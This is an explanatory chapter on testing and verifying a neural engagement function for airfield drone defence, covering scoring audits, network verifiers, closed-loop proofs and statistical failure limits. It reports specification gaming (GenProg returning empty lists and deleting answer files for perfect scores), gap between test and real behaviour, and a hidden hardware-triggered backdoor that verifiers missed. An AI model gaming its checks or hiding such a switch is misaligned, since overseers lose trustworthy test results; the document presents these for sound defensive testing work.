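Withheld scenarios also become less reliable as a test the more often they are reused. Suppose the developers submit 50 versions of the function, each of which fails in 1 of 1,000 cases, and the testers run every version on the same 3,000 withheld cases. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If the versions fail on unrelated cases, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The developers would then field that version because of its perfect score, although it is no better than the other 49. Testers should limit the number of submissions and keep a final set that they use only once.

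### Reviewing surprising wins

Feldt's overflow was found because the scores looked too good. Testers can rely less on luck by calculating the best possible score beforehand. An aircraft that lands at 70 metres per second and stops within 100 metres must decelerate at an average of at least 70² / (2 × 100) = 24.5 m/s², or about 2.5 g, so a simulated stop with no force is physically impossible. Similarly, if the airfield's interceptors fly at 100 metres per second, a run that records a hit at 2 km after 12 seconds must contain an error.

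The testers should also watch the best runs, not just the failures. This is a good way to catch absurd behaviour, such as a robot vibrating across the floor, but reviewers may miss an exploit that raises the success rate from 90% to 93%. They can also disagree about what they see. Experts commented live on the AlphaDogfight finals, but watching Heron's attacks did not settle whether they were good tactics or a product of the scoring.

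### Auditing the scoring code and the logs

Testers can check the scoring code by giving it systems that ought to fail. At the airfield, these could include a function that always holds fire, one that refers everything, one that answers at random and one that crashes. If any of them gets a good mark, the code has a fault. Lehman and colleagues describe a program-repair tool called GenProg that had to fix a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list. In another experiment, one of its candidate programs deleted the files containing the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave every candidate perfect marks. Testers can prevent this by keeping the answers and the scoring code on a computer that the system can't reach.

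An audit of this kind would have found nothing wrong with the AlphaDogfight scoring, because the code presumably calculated damage as the organisers intended. It can't show whether the measure itself leaves out something the commander cares about. Finding such an omission requires going back to the hazard analysis.

Auditors may also miss the relevant runs. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents. That search left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Richard and colleagues see the summer's failures as signs that testing is still largely ad hoc.

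### Telling simulated inputs from real ones

For a small network like the airfield's, testers can measure how much room there is to behave differently in a test. They mix equal numbers of simulated and real sensor records and train a separate classifier to tell them apart. The best possible classifier is right with probability

1/2 + D/2

where D is the largest difference there can be between simulation and reality in how often any function of those inputs gives a particular output. If the best possible classifier is right 55% of the time, D is 0.1. A function that wrongly recommends engagement in 0.1% of simulated cases might then do so in up to 10.1% of real ones.

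For D to be as low as 0.001, even the best classifier could be right no more than 50.05% of the time, and measuring accuracy that finely would take about four million records. The testers also know only how well their own classifier does, and a better one might exist. The method is therefore more useful for finding differences to repair than for showing that D is this small. If the classifier succeeds because every simulated hostile drone has a radar size of exactly 0.01 m², the developers can vary the sizes and retrain the function.

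## Proving bounds on the network and on the system it controls

Searches and trained adversaries can show that a fault exists, but only a proof can rule one out for every input in a stated region. Programs called verifiers look for such proofs, usually by searching for an input that violates the property being checked. A verifier may find one, which testers can then run as an ordinary test, or it may prove that none exists, or run out of time. A sound verifier never declares a false property proved. A complete verifier also settles every property if given enough time.

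### A proof by hand

The main methods all work on a network small enough to check on paper. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and two units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The network's output is y = h₁ + h₂. Suppose y is the score for "engage" and "hold fire" always scores 1.25. The network never recommends engaging if y always stays below 1.25. Running it at the four corners of the input square gives outputs of 0, 1, 0 and 1, all below 1.25, but this doesn't prove that y stays below 1.25 in the rest of the square.

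Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get a bound. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 1 and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too high to prove the rule, because the method treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. In fact, h₁ reaches 1 only when x₂ is 0, and h₂ only when x₂ is 1.

A linear relaxation keeps track of that connection. It replaces the bent function max(0, z) with a straight line that is never below it. For z between −1 and 1, the line (z + 1)/2 works, because it meets the function at both ends and lies above it in between. This gives

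h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2

Adding the two cancels x₂ and gives y ≤ x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 1.5. This bound is better than 2 but still above 1.25.

Splitting into cases removes the remaining error, because the network is linear once each unit is known to be on or off.

| h₁ | h₂ | Output | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| on | off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
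| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, and the rule holds with a margin of 0.25.

Two units give four cases, but the 128 units of the airfield's network could give 2¹²⁸. Branch-and-bound avoids most of them by computing a relaxed bound before each split. In the small network, if h₁ is off, then y = h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split on h₂. If h₁ is on, the relaxed bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits on h₂ as well, which makes three cases instead of four. In a large network, a single good bound can cover every setting of the remaining units.

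A verifier can also split the inputs. For x₁ between 0 and 0.5, interval arithmetic already gives y ≤ 1. For x₁ between 0.5 and 1, the relaxation gives a bound of 1.33, but splitting that range in half gives 0.9 for the lower half and 1.2 for the upper, which is enough. The bound approaches 1 as the verifier splits x₁ more finely, but never reaches it.

### Reluplex and the ACAS Xu networks

Much of the research on verifying networks has used ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for uncrewed aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table of scores takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so its developers tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds), 300 units in six layers, and five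 outputs.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could handle networks of this size. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. Reluplex gives every unit trial values, which may be inconsistent at first; for example, a unit might receive −0.3 and output 0.5. It then repairs one inconsistency at a time, and splits a unit into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle the rest.

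On eight simple test problems with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver managed three. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (low scores are better) | 45 | proved for 41, out of time on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
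| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | 42 | proved for all | 8 hours |
| The same, second version | 42 | proved for all | 3 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | out of time | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample found | 11 hours |

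Another property required that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. The networks strongly tended to repeat their previous advice, which Katz and colleagues report was acceptable. The fault was in the requirement, and the airfield's testers should expect some of their own counterexamples to reveal faulty requirements too.

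### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers have become far faster since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on hardware of equal cost. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The 2025 edition had only 8 teams, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

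The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It works much like the proof by hand, combining linear relaxation with branch-and-bound, but runs on a graphics processor. Vibecheck, which its developers produced in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second, solving 92%.

Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. One of them, PyRAT, proved the first property in the table above for all 45 networks, taking less than three seconds per network, excluding start-up. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement over the earlier 110 hours.

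| Networks | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | α,β-CROWN's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 proved, of 200 |
| Traffic sign recognisers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | none proved, 36 refuted, of 45 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 proved, of 18 |

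The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem on VGG16, the largest network in the competition, but only 62% of those on transformers a thousandth of the size. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the region, and some of the VGG16 problems allowed only a single pixel to change, which keeps that number low. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than max(0, z).

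Verification tools should be able to handle the airfield's function. It has 128 units, the same number as the sentence classifiers, and two tools solved all 1,080 problems on those classifiers within 20 seconds each. The airfield's proof would take longer, because its rule on valid replies covers the whole operating envelope, while those problems covered small boxes around variants of one sentence. But a verifier would probably need far fewer steps than the 95 trillion runs it took to check that rule with a grid of tests and a safety margin.

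Verifiers are software and have bugs. The organisers marked at least one answer wrong for eight of the 13 tools. α,β-CROWN had one wrong answer, on a set of problems designed to catch such errors, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. False proofs are especially hard to notice, because the organisers usually learn of one only if another tool finds a counterexample. For example, ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the designers of those problems had removed most cases with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose unsound tools. SobolBox reports a property as proved when extensive sampling finds no violation, a method its developer describes as unsound.

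The airfield's testers should therefore run at least two independent verifiers and try them first on networks with planted faults. In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

### Why exact checking is hard

Katz and colleagues also proved that exact checking is NP-complete, by showing how to turn a well-known logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle, 3-SAT, gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit can evaluate a clause:

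y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network that adds up y for n clauses can output n only if all the clauses can be true together. A verifier that always worked quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in the class NP. No known method does this in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

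The Exponential Time Hypothesis made a stronger claim, that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Many arguments that exact verification must also take exponential time relied on it. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Those arguments have lost their support, but exact verification is still NP-complete, and subexponential time can still grow faster than any polynomial.

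Worst-case theory is a poor guide to how much work it takes to verify a particular network. For the last property in the Reluplex table, 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but Reluplex made only 116,697 splits.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

Each of the ACAS Xu properties above concerns a single piece of advice. An aircraft can receive sensible advice every second and still collide, because each turn changes the situation for the next piece of advice. Proving that the aircraft stays safe requires analysing the closed loop, meaning the network together with the aircraft and surroundings that the network's outputs affect.

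A common method computes reachable sets. The verifier starts with every possible initial state, bounds the network's outputs over that set, works out every state the vehicle could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for the number of steps computed.

Errors in the bounds can build up. Suppose a learned function steers an interceptor back to a planned line. Every second it measures the sideways offset x and corrects half of it, so the correction is u = x/2 and the next offset is x − u. The interceptor starts within 1 metre of the line. A verifier using plain intervals bounds x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5, then subtracts them as if they were unrelated.

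| Time (s) | True range of offsets | Range from plain intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 m | ±1 m |
| 1 | ±0.5 m | ±1.5 m |
| 2 | ±0.25 m | ±2.25 m |
| 10 | ±0.001 m | ±58 m |

The interceptor settles onto its line, but this verifier could not prove that it stays within 20 metres. Better tools describe x and u with shared variables, so the subtraction gives exactly x/2. A real network is not linear, so relaxing its units adds slack at every step. If the slack were 0.1 metres a second, the computed range would settle at ±0.2 metres, because the steering halves the range at every step. Where small differences grow over time, as when one aircraft turns left and another right, the slack grows too.

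Verifiers can split the initial set into smaller pieces to reduce the slack, but the number of pieces may become very large. For a simplified system related to ACAS Xu, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, one analysis used 74 million pieces and 227 hours of processor time.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran worked backwards from every situation in which the two aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. They divided these situations into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they computed exactly which situations one second earlier could have led to it, and kept those in which the network would have given the advice that led there. They repeated this until no earlier situation remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter begins. To keep the number of network runs finite, they rounded positions,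 headings and speeds before giving them to the network.

The program was meant to prove the system safe, but within a minute it found encounters that ended in a near collision. These also happened when the original network ran without rounding. In one, the system's own aircraft was already moving out of the path of an aircraft catching up from behind when the network turned it back into that path. Reluplex had proved properties of single decisions for the same 45 networks, but those proofs were never meant to rule out such an encounter.

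Random simulation also found near collisions, but in 150 million simulated encounters at constant relative altitude, none occurred with the system's own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found one at 882 feet per second, so a tester who had only the simulations might have wrongly concluded that a faster aircraft was safe.

Bak and Tran did prove safety, in 32 minutes, for the rounded system when its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof assumes perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It also checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in under half a second, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran call this a simplification and name a known way to extend the analysis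 to the time between checks.

### Barrier certificates

Reachable sets usually cover a limited number of steps. A barrier certificate can prove safety for an unlimited time, without following the system step by step. It is a function B of the state s that meets three conditions:

- B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state
- if B(s) ≤ 0 now, then B ≤ 0 after one more step, whatever the enemy does within the operating envelope

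A system that starts with B at or below zero can then never reach an unsafe state. For the interceptor, B = |x| − 1 works. If |x| is at most 1, the next offset is half as large, so the next value of B is below zero. An interceptor that starts within a metre of its line therefore stays within a metre of it, however long it flies.

The third condition concerns a single step, so an ordinary network verifier can check it if the vehicle's motion can be built into the network. Finding B is the hard part. Developers often train a second network to serve as B and then use a verifier to check whether it meets the conditions. Ladner and colleagues include 12 problems of this kind, where the conditions must hold over the whole state space. Three tools settled all 12, and six of the proposed certificates were false, so a learned certificate can't be relied on until a verifier has checked it.

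Those systems had between two and six state variables. If each of the thirty drones attacking the airfield needs three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, the state has 180 variables. The third condition also has to assume a limit on how sharply the drones can turn, which is the same guess about the enemy's equipment that the game-based proofs for ACAS X required.

A proof about a controlled vehicle applies to a model of that vehicle. In another set of problems, two tools proved 68 stability properties for a controller that steers a small four-rotor aircraft. The controller's designers had replaced the equations of flight with a small neural network trained to approximate them, which made the problem easier for verifiers. To extend the proofs to the real aircraft, engineers would also have to bound the difference between the aircraft and this approximation, and include enough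 margin in the certificate to cover it.

### Allowing for errors in the inputs

Sensors are never exact, and an enemy can make them worse by jamming. A robustness proof shows that the network's output stays the same for every input within a distance δ of a given one. Katz and colleagues tried this at five arbitrarily chosen points of one ACAS Xu network. At three of them, Reluplex proved that no change of up to 0.1 in each input could alter the advice. At another, it proved the same for changes of up to 0.025 but found a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advice. Proofs for larger regions took much longer. At one of the points, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

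Testers can extend such proofs to a whole engagement. Suppose they simulate ten decisions with perfect sensors, and a verifier proves at each one that a range error of up to 30 metres would not change the recommendation. Then any errors within that limit lead to the same ten recommendations and the same outcome. If errors could lead to either of two recommendations at three of the decisions, the testers have to simulate up to 2³ = 8 versions of the engagement, with new proofs for each. The worst result among them is a lower bound on performance, but only for that starting position and enemy flight path.

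A more general proof would compare all pairs of nearby inputs at once. The verifier would then have to analyse two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of units. In 2017 this was feasible only for small networks. In 2026, VNN-COMP adopted a new format that lets testers directly write rules comparing pairs of inputs. One new set of 50 problems tested whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that raising an input never moves the output the wrong way. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50. The airfield's testers could use the same format to prove their metamorphic relation, that adding a friendly aircraft never changes "hold fire" to "engage".

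### The verified network and the fielded one

A verifier usually analyses an ideal network that computes with exact numbers, but a computer rounds after every operation. In the common single-precision format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0 when computed from left to right. The result is 1 if the computer does the subtraction first or uses double precision.

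Floating-point errors in ordinary networks are usually tiny and matter when two scores are nearly equal, but someone can look for such cases on purpose. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched efficiently for inputs that violated a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

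Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a verifier that rounds carefully and correctly bounds the ideal network may still be wrong about the fielded one, because different processors add numbers in different orders. They hid a switch in a network, based on sums like the one above, that detects the precision or order of the arithmetic. The network behaves well as an ideal model but badly on the chosen hardware for most inputs. All the verifiers they tested missed the switch.

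An attacker would have to alter the weights before fielding and know what hardware the weapon uses. An enemy outside the airfield can't do that, but a compromised supplier might.

Testers of a small network can guard against rounding errors fairly simply, by calculating how large they can get. When a computer adds n single-precision numbers, in any order, the error is at most about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × the sum of their absolute values. For 64 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, that is about 0.00004. If the verifier proves that the score for "engage" is always at least 0.01 below the highest score, errors of that size are probably harmless, though the testers still have to track them through the later layers. The hidden switch would have an error bound of about 6, which should alert anyone who calculates it.

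Such bounds can become too loose to be useful in deep networks. *Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (2026) considers the existing remedies, including large safety allowances, far too inefficient for practical use. It also points to a problem with quantization, which means storing a network's weights with fewer digits. Engineers often quantize a network when they move it to a small onboard computer. The quantized network computes a slightly different function, so the old proof may fail for inputs near the boundary between two recommendations.

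The airfield's engineers should therefore quantize the network first and verify the version they will field. If that version uses whole-number arithmetic without overflow, the order of addition no longer affects the result. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which is similar, as a possible way to get guarantees that hold in use. Other researchers are trying to verify the floating-point computation itself, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

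Rounding has affected how researchers score verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that broke a rule's limits by a small tolerance, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both would get full marks. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output passes only within the tolerance still earns points, but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof.

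### Disguises and camera images

Robustness proofs for images usually allow every pixel to change by up to some small amount ε. Raising ε even slightly can lower both a network's accuracy and the share of images a verifier can prove robust. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to be easy to verify, on small colour photographs with pixel values from 0 to 1. With ε = 2/255, one network classified 84% of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove 66% of them both correct and robust. A network trained for ε = 8/255 classified only 57% correctly, and 35% were proved both correct and robust.

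A proof for ε = 2/255 would have been true but would not have covered the Marines who approached DARPA's detector inside a cardboard box, because they changed the image far more than that. If a box changes the pixels it covers by 0.4, or 102/255, the change is about fifty times the limit in the proof.

Making ε large enough to include the box doesn't work either. At ε = 0.5, the region around every image includes a grey picture with all pixels at 0.5. That picture would have to be labelled "person" because it is within 0.5 of a photograph of a soldier, and "no person" because it is also within 0.5 of a photograph of an empty field. The set of images that show a person in disguise is not a ball around any one photograph, and nobody knows how to define it as limits on pixels.

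Some researchers verify networks against physical changes, such as a movement of the camera. In one VNN-COMP set, the best tools settled 99 of 100 such problems, 93 of them with proofs. But the movements were tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres in either direction. Covering one centimetre along a single line would take 500 of these ranges end to end, and a camera on a vibrating mast also moves sideways and rotates.

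Another approach replaces the camera with a generator, a network that draws images from a few numbers. In one set of problems, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that vary the scene, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier works with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and the rule it checks is simply that the estimate must be close to the distance the generator received. The best tools settled 20 of 21 problems, proving the rule in eight and refuting it in twelve.

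Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator's training photographs contained no drones painted to look like birds, it probably can't produce an image of one, and the proof is no evidence of how the recogniser would classify such a drone. A rule covering every real camera image of a friendly aircraft would require an exact test for whether an image shows one. The engineers trained the recogniser because they could not write that test by hand.

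The airfield's testers can still prove rules about what happens after recognition, such as the rule on valid replies. That proof holds for any size, speed or number of birds the sensors report, so it doesn't depend on the cameras being right. But they have to measure how often the recogniser itself is wrong.

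## Putting a statistical limit on the failure rate

No proof covers the recogniser or the defence as a whole, with its real sensors, weather and operators. The airfield's testers therefore have to estimate from trials how often each one fails.

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and testers draw n cases independently from the mix it will meet in use. The chance that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the testers find the failure rate at which that chance is only 5%:

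(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The exact limit after 20 live trials without a failure is 13.9%, or about one in seven. After 300 it is about 1%, and it takes 2,995 to reach 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular function meets the limit. A function whose true failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

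### After a failure

If the system fails once, the limit is the value of p at which the chance of no more than one failure is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05

| Failures | Limit after 20 trials | Limit after 300 trials | Trials needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.9% | 1.0% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 21.6% | 1.6% | 4,742 |
| 2 | 28.3% | 2.1% | about 6,300 |

These figures hold only if the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand. Suppose they plan 2,995 trials, see one failure, then continue to 4,742 and accept the function if it doesn't fail again. A function that fails in exactly 0.1% of cases has two chances to pass, and it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. A third chance at 6,300 trials raises that to about 9%.

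Sequential designs avoid this by dividing the 5% in advance. For example, the testers could agree to accept the function after 3,220 trials with no failure or after 5,770 with one, which keeps the total risk below 5%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, present a more refined design for comparing two robot policies. The evaluators fix an error rate and a maximum number of trials, then check after each pair of trials whether they can stop. This design took up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that giving partial credit can reduce the number of trials further, and *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies.

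A valid test design needs at least 2,995 failure-free trials to establish a failure-rate limit of 0.1%, because with fewer, too many functions that fail at that rate would pass by luck. Sequential designs save trials mainly by rejecting bad functions early. Like the simple formula, they assume that trials are independent and drawn from an unchanging mix of cases.

### Rates too low to test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the average time to a failure is 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one copy of the software and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

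Engineers could try to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they repair bugs. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours is

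t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer can give only a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of another million. A good record with earlier products adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all ten past projects, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding in the next.

The best-known version of the argument concerns self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the think tank RAND, Kalra and Paddock start from the 2013 American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles and assume 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

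| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers', if no one dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate to within 20% of its true value | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 500 years |
| Rate of reported injuries no higher than human drivers', if there are none in the test | 3.9 million | 2 months |

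A critic on an engineers' mailing list called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the RAND calculation is about whether to allow mass use, and 100,000 cars on the road would already be mass use. The reply also applies to weapons, since an armed force can't field a weapon widely to test whether it is fit for wide use.

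The last row of the table shows that trials can establish more modest rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) of Britain's defence laboratory argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that act rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. The airfield's function may be one of these. At 1,000 simulated engagements a second, testers could complete 3 billion runs in 35 days, enough to support a limit of one failure in a billion. But that limit applies only to the function's behavior in the simulator. Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for AI weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights.

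### Using evidence from before the trials

By the time of the live trials, the airfield's team already has evidence from proofs, simulations and a hazard analysis. Bayesian methods express this evidence as a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and then update it with the trial results. But nobody can justify a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior's details.

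Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor for much less, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000". It then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable answer. Let θ be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most ε, and let p be the limit that the trials have to support. After n trials without failure, the lowest confidence in that limit is

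C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

This worst case assumes that a good function only just meets ε and that a bad one is only just above p, where trials have the most trouble telling the two apart. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and p at 1 in 1,000, the airfield would need these numbers of trials for 95% confidence:

| Confidence before the trials that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free trials needed |
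|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's problem. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. A death during testing greatly increases the mileage required. In one example with a single death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion.

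The result depends heavily on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that proved safe over long use. Hardly any such record exists for learned weapons. An assessor who bases the 90% partly on simulated runs can't count those runs again as trials. The choice of worst case also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows that a prior that is cautious for one claim, such as a limit on the failure rate, may not be cautious for another, such as the chance of surviving the next 100 engagements.

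### Pooling simulated and live results

Another way to save live trials is to use them to correct the simulator. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, repeat each live trial in simulation, run many more simulations, and compute

estimate = average simulated result + average of (live result − simulated result) over the pairs

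Suppose the airfield's defence succeeds in 54 of 60 live trials and in 57 of the 60 matching simulations. The simulated success rate is too high by 3/60, or 5 percentage points. If the success rate over all simulations is 96%, the corrected estimate is 91%. On tasks for robot arms, Badithela and colleagues needed 20–25% fewer live trials for an equally precise result. They assume that the trial conditions are independent draws from the conditions of interest. They describe one case where the simulator was too inaccurate to help.

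Pooling helps much less when failures are rare. If all 60 pairs succeed, the live trials show only that in at most 4.9% of cases the simulator predicts success and the defence fails. The formula for 60 perfect trials gives the same 4.9% limit without a simulator.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

Like the zero-failure formula, conformal prediction requires no assumptions about which conditions cause failures, but it works with scores instead of pass/fail results. Suppose the testers run 999 engagements and rank their robustness scores. If the next engagement comes from the same mix of conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the new ranking. The chance that it falls below the tenth-lowest earlier score is therefore at most 10/1,000, or 1%. If that tenth-lowest score is 0.03, the testers can expect the next run to keep the rule by a margin of at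 least 0.03 with 99% probability, however the network works.

After 20 runs, the next score has a 1 in 21 chance, or 4.8%, of being the lowest so far. That is much lower than the 13.9% limit for 20 perfect trials, but it is a weaker guarantee because it is an average over all the sets of 20 runs that the testers might have drawn. The 13.9% limit allows for the possibility that they drew a lucky set.

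For a recogniser, conformal methods return a set of labels, such as "drone or bird", that includes the right label in a chosen share of cases. The airfield could require the function to refer any object given more than one label. But if one object in 100 is a hostile drone, the sets could leave out the right label for every hostile drone and still be correct 99% of the time. Testers can prevent this by calibrating separately on hostile drones, if they have recorded enough of them.

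Other distribution-free limits apply to average scores. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, implies with 95% confidence that the true average of a score between 0 and 1 is no more than √(ln 20 / 2n) worse than the measured one. For 300 trials without a failure, that gives a limit of 7.1%, while the exact formula gives 1.0%, so testers should use the exact formula for pass/fail results.

All these methods require future cases to be comparable with past ones. The ranking argument works only if the next engagement could just as well have been any of the 999 before it. If an enemy finds a tactic that confuses the function, the next ten attacks may all score lower than anything in the tests.

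### Changed conditions

Testers can sometimes adjust the limit for a change in conditions if they know how large the change is. If no situation is more than w times as common in use as it was in testing, the failure rate in use is at most w times the rate in testing. With w = 5, a limit of 0.1% becomes 0.5%. But if slow drones flying among birds made up 1 in 2,000 test cases and the enemy now sends nothing else, w is 2,000 and the limit becomes a useless 200%.

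Moving a function to new conditions can greatly raise the limit that testing puts on its failure rate, even if the function fails no more often there. Suppose it passed 1,000 trials, which gives a limit of 0.3%, and 20 of those trials were in snow. For snow alone, the limit is 13.9%. At a northern base where it snows half the time, the overall limit is therefore about 7%.

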